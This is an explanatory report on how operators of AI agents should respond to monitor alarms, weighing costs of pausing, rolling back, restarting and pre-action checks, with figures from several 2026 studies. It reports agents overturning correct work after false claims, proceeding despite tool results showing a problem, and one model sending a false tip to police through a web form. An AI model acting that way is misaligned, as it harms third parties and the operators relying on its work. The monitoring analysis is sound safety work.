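An alarm on a pump is valuable because it leads to a known repair, such as replacing a bearing. An operator can respond to an alarm about an agent within seconds and for a few cents, but the response may not fix the run, and it can ruin one that was going well. In experiments, responding has been worthwhile when the alarms were almost never false, but it has often done harm when they were only predictions of failure.

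### When acting is worth the cost

The basic rule is the same for pumps and agents. Act when

probability of a fault × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose replacing the pump's bearing at a planned stop costs $2,000 and prevents a breakdown that would cost $20,000. The owner should replace the bearing if the probability of a fault is above 10%. In the earlier example, 65% of the alarms about failing pumps were correct, so replacing the bearing after an alarm avoids an expected loss of $13,000.

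For an agent, the loss avoided also depends on whether the response works. Suppose a failed booking costs the company $10 in staff time. Restarting a run costs $0.40 and rescues 45% of failing runs, so restarting a failing run avoids $4.50 in losses on average. If 83% of alarms are correct, the expected saving is about $3.74 per alarm, which is more than the $0.40 cost, so restarting is worthwhile.

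The rule can justify acting on an alarm that is probably false. In the earlier example, only 0.9% of the misbehaviour alarms were correct. If checking each alarm takes $5 of a person's time, the company pays about $560 for every bad run it finds. This is worth paying if each bad run would otherwise do more than $560 of damage and the check comes early enough to prevent it.

These calculations leave out the harm a response can do to a healthy run. Technicians occasionally damage a healthy pump by opening it, but for some agents this kind of harm outweighs all the benefits of the monitor.

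### What each response restores

| Response | What it restores | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Nothing, but it prevents further actions | Everything the agent has already done |
| Ask a person | Whatever the person can correct | The model, and any harm done before the person replies |
| Roll back to an earlier step | The agent's text at that step, and any files or records the operator saved | The model, and effects outside the operator's systems |
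| Restart the run | A clean text with none of the earlier mistakes | The model, and any changes nobody has undone |
| Withdraw the model | The behaviour of whatever replaces it | Everything the withdrawn model did |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an operator can always roll back the text an agent works from by deleting the later steps, but can undo the agent's changes to the outside world only if the actions that caused them are reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of any file, setting or database record just before an agent overwrites or deletes it. These copies protect the operator's own systems but can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

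The operator also has to know how far to roll back. Liu and colleagues intended TrajAD to locate a run's first error, so that the run could return to the step before it and keep the earlier work. But TrajAD often picks the wrong step, and if that step is too late, the text kept after the rollback still contains the original mistake.

The right response also depends on what is at stake. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm on less evidence for a destructive action than for information gathering. This follows from the cost rule, because a larger loss justifies acting at a lower probability. After an alarm, the system chooses the least disruptive response available.

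Replacing a pitted bearing removes the damage, but restarting a failed agent run keeps the same model, prompt and tools. Restarting therefore helps only if the failure was partly due to chance. In the repeated attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, agents had mixed results on only 22% to 41% of tasks. On the rest, they always succeeded or always failed, although more attempts would have turned up more mixed results.

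To remove a lasting fault, the operator has to change the prompt, a tool or the model. If the fault might be deliberate misbehaviour, restarting also gives the same model another chance to misbehave, so it is safer to pause the run and withdraw the model.

### Repairing runs that fail a check

Dubey tested repair on 120 runs, using explicit checks rather than the statistical monitor to raise the alarms. Each flagged run went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Dubey compared several messages on the 55 runs that were really wrong, repeating each test three times:

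| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| An instruction to check its work again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| The check's full finding, with figures | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

The first row shows how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It was the only message that did clearly better than luck after Dubey corrected for having tested several. Giving the agent more information did not help further. The full finding recovered no more failures than the name alone, even though it contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

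The repairs broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none. Results were worse in 25 runs with planted faults, where the behavioural monitor triggered the repairs. Retrying fixed four of the five runs where the agent had switched goals, but no runs with other types of fault. If a tool is broken, a second call returns the same broken result. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the only benefit was that the run ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

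### Interrupting runs that would have succeeded

Acting on a monitor's alarms can make an agent fail more often, even when the monitor predicts failure well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict at each step whether a run would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

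They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (varied tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (chores in a simulated home). Each cell gives the success rate without the critic, followed by the best result from four versions of the intervention:

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
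| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a short formula. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and b the share of good runs that it breaks. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)b

which is positive only when p > b / (r + b).

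In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the intervention turned about 12% of Qwen's failing runs into successes and about 56% of its successful runs into failures. The 56% is a rough estimate because Qwen succeeded so rarely. At these rates, the intervention could raise the overall success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and few companies would deploy such an agent. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. The best gain in the full test was 2.8 points, so the prediction was too high but in the right direction.

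A better critic would not have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% when the system intervened just as often but at random, which suggests that interrupting the agent caused most of the harm. Nearly all of the harm occurred in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer abandoned it and began searching. Even intervening only in the runs that would otherwise have failed would have gained just 4 to 8 points.

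An operator therefore needs to predict whether intervening will help, which is different from predicting failure. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replayed ALFWorld runs and tried alternative actions from the same point. It trained one predictor on whether the run failed and another on how much intervening helped. The second predictor reduced regret, the value lost by not making the best choice, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

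A false warning can also lead an agent to damage finished work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models tasks in which correct work was followed by a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The agent could not get the facts needed to check the claim, so it should have kept the work and asked for evidence. The models damaged the work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that it was right. The false claims came from simulated colleagues and project files, not from a monitor, but an agent might react the same way to a monitor's false alarm.

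### Letting the run finish

Agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in agents' work on websites and desktop applications. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%. A monitor that intervened at the first sign of an error would interrupt many of these recoveries, though the study didn't test any interventions.

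Li and colleagues compared intervening during a run with waiting until the end. One method paused the agent whenever its stated confidence fell below 80 and told it to reconsider its plan. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90 and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers with a similar number of steps, for both models and on all three sets of research questions. Accuracy kept rising with each attempt, up to the limit of ten runs.

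This fits their finding that confidence predicts failure well only at the end. It also agrees with a calculation by Vasudev and colleagues that always choosing the better of two answers to each HotPotQA task would gain 7 to 11 points, more than perfectly targeted interruptions would, though every task would have to be run twice.

Waiting works well for research because searching the web changes nothing. But if the flight-booking agent has already paid for the wrong flight, it may buy a second ticket when restarted.

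Restarting can also be expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied AI models that control a simulated robot arm, and assumed that resetting the robot costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. Stopping a failing attempt saves only the time it would have wasted, so they calculated how many false alarms a monitor could afford:

highest affordable false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a needless reset)

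One control model failed in 13.7% of attempts. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Resetting after an alarm saved the equivalent of 0.079 resets per failure on average, while a needless reset wasted the equivalent of 1.24, including the replacement attempt. To break even, the monitor could flag at most 1.0% of good attempts, but it flagged 7.25%. For the two stronger control models, even a detector that recognised every failure at the start could flag only 2.0% to 3.3% of good attempts and still break even.

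No tested monitor was clearly better than never intervening on those two models. Restarting a software agent usually costs far less than resetting a robot, so these limits don't carry over directly. But early stopping wasn't worthwhile in the software tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed either, and the monitor would have had to be much more accurate to make it so. The response to an alarm matters as much as the monitor. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

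### Checking before an irreversible action

Stopping an irreversible action before it happens avoids the whole loss, but trying to roll it back afterward avoids none of it, however accurate the alarm. Suppose the booking agent is about to cancel a $500 ticket that the airline won't reinstate, and 1% of its cancellations are mistakes. If a person's check costs $2 and always catches the mistake, it avoids an expected loss of $5 when done before the cancellation and nothing when done after.

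Briefly holding an action also does little harm to a healthy run. If a check stops 90% of wrong actions and spoils 1% of right ones, the formula from Vasudev and colleagues gives a threshold failure rate of 1.1%, compared with 82% for the critic on ALFWorld. The reviewer's time raises the real threshold, but the reviewer is needed only at the few steps that could do lasting damage.

Such a check is easier than early warning because it only has to decide whether one proposed action is acceptable now. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested this on simulated airline tasks. Before any tool call that would change a record, ordinary code read the database and checked the call against the airline's rules, such as whether a reservation qualified for cancellation. If the call broke a rule, the code rejected it and told the agent why. This prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which the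 agent silently left the database in the wrong state, and it also improved results on a separate set of tasks.

A good reason to put the check outside the model is that an agent may continue after receiving evidence of a problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined 1,637 runs that the agent should have stopped because of a problem that only a tool result could reveal. In 27.6% of them, the agent received that result and went ahead anyway. It acted before the problem was visible in only 1.2% of the runs, so most of these failures would not have needed an earlier warning.

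Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on two of their models. Without safeguards, the agents damaged correct work in 42% of runs. This fell to 12% when the harness held destructive tool calls until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the action again. A written instruction to find evidence first reduced it to 13%, but it relies on the model following it.

These checks protect only against actions that someone has classified as risky. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police by submitting a form on a website, which agents routinely do for harmless reasons. A harness that held only deletions and payments would have let the tip through.
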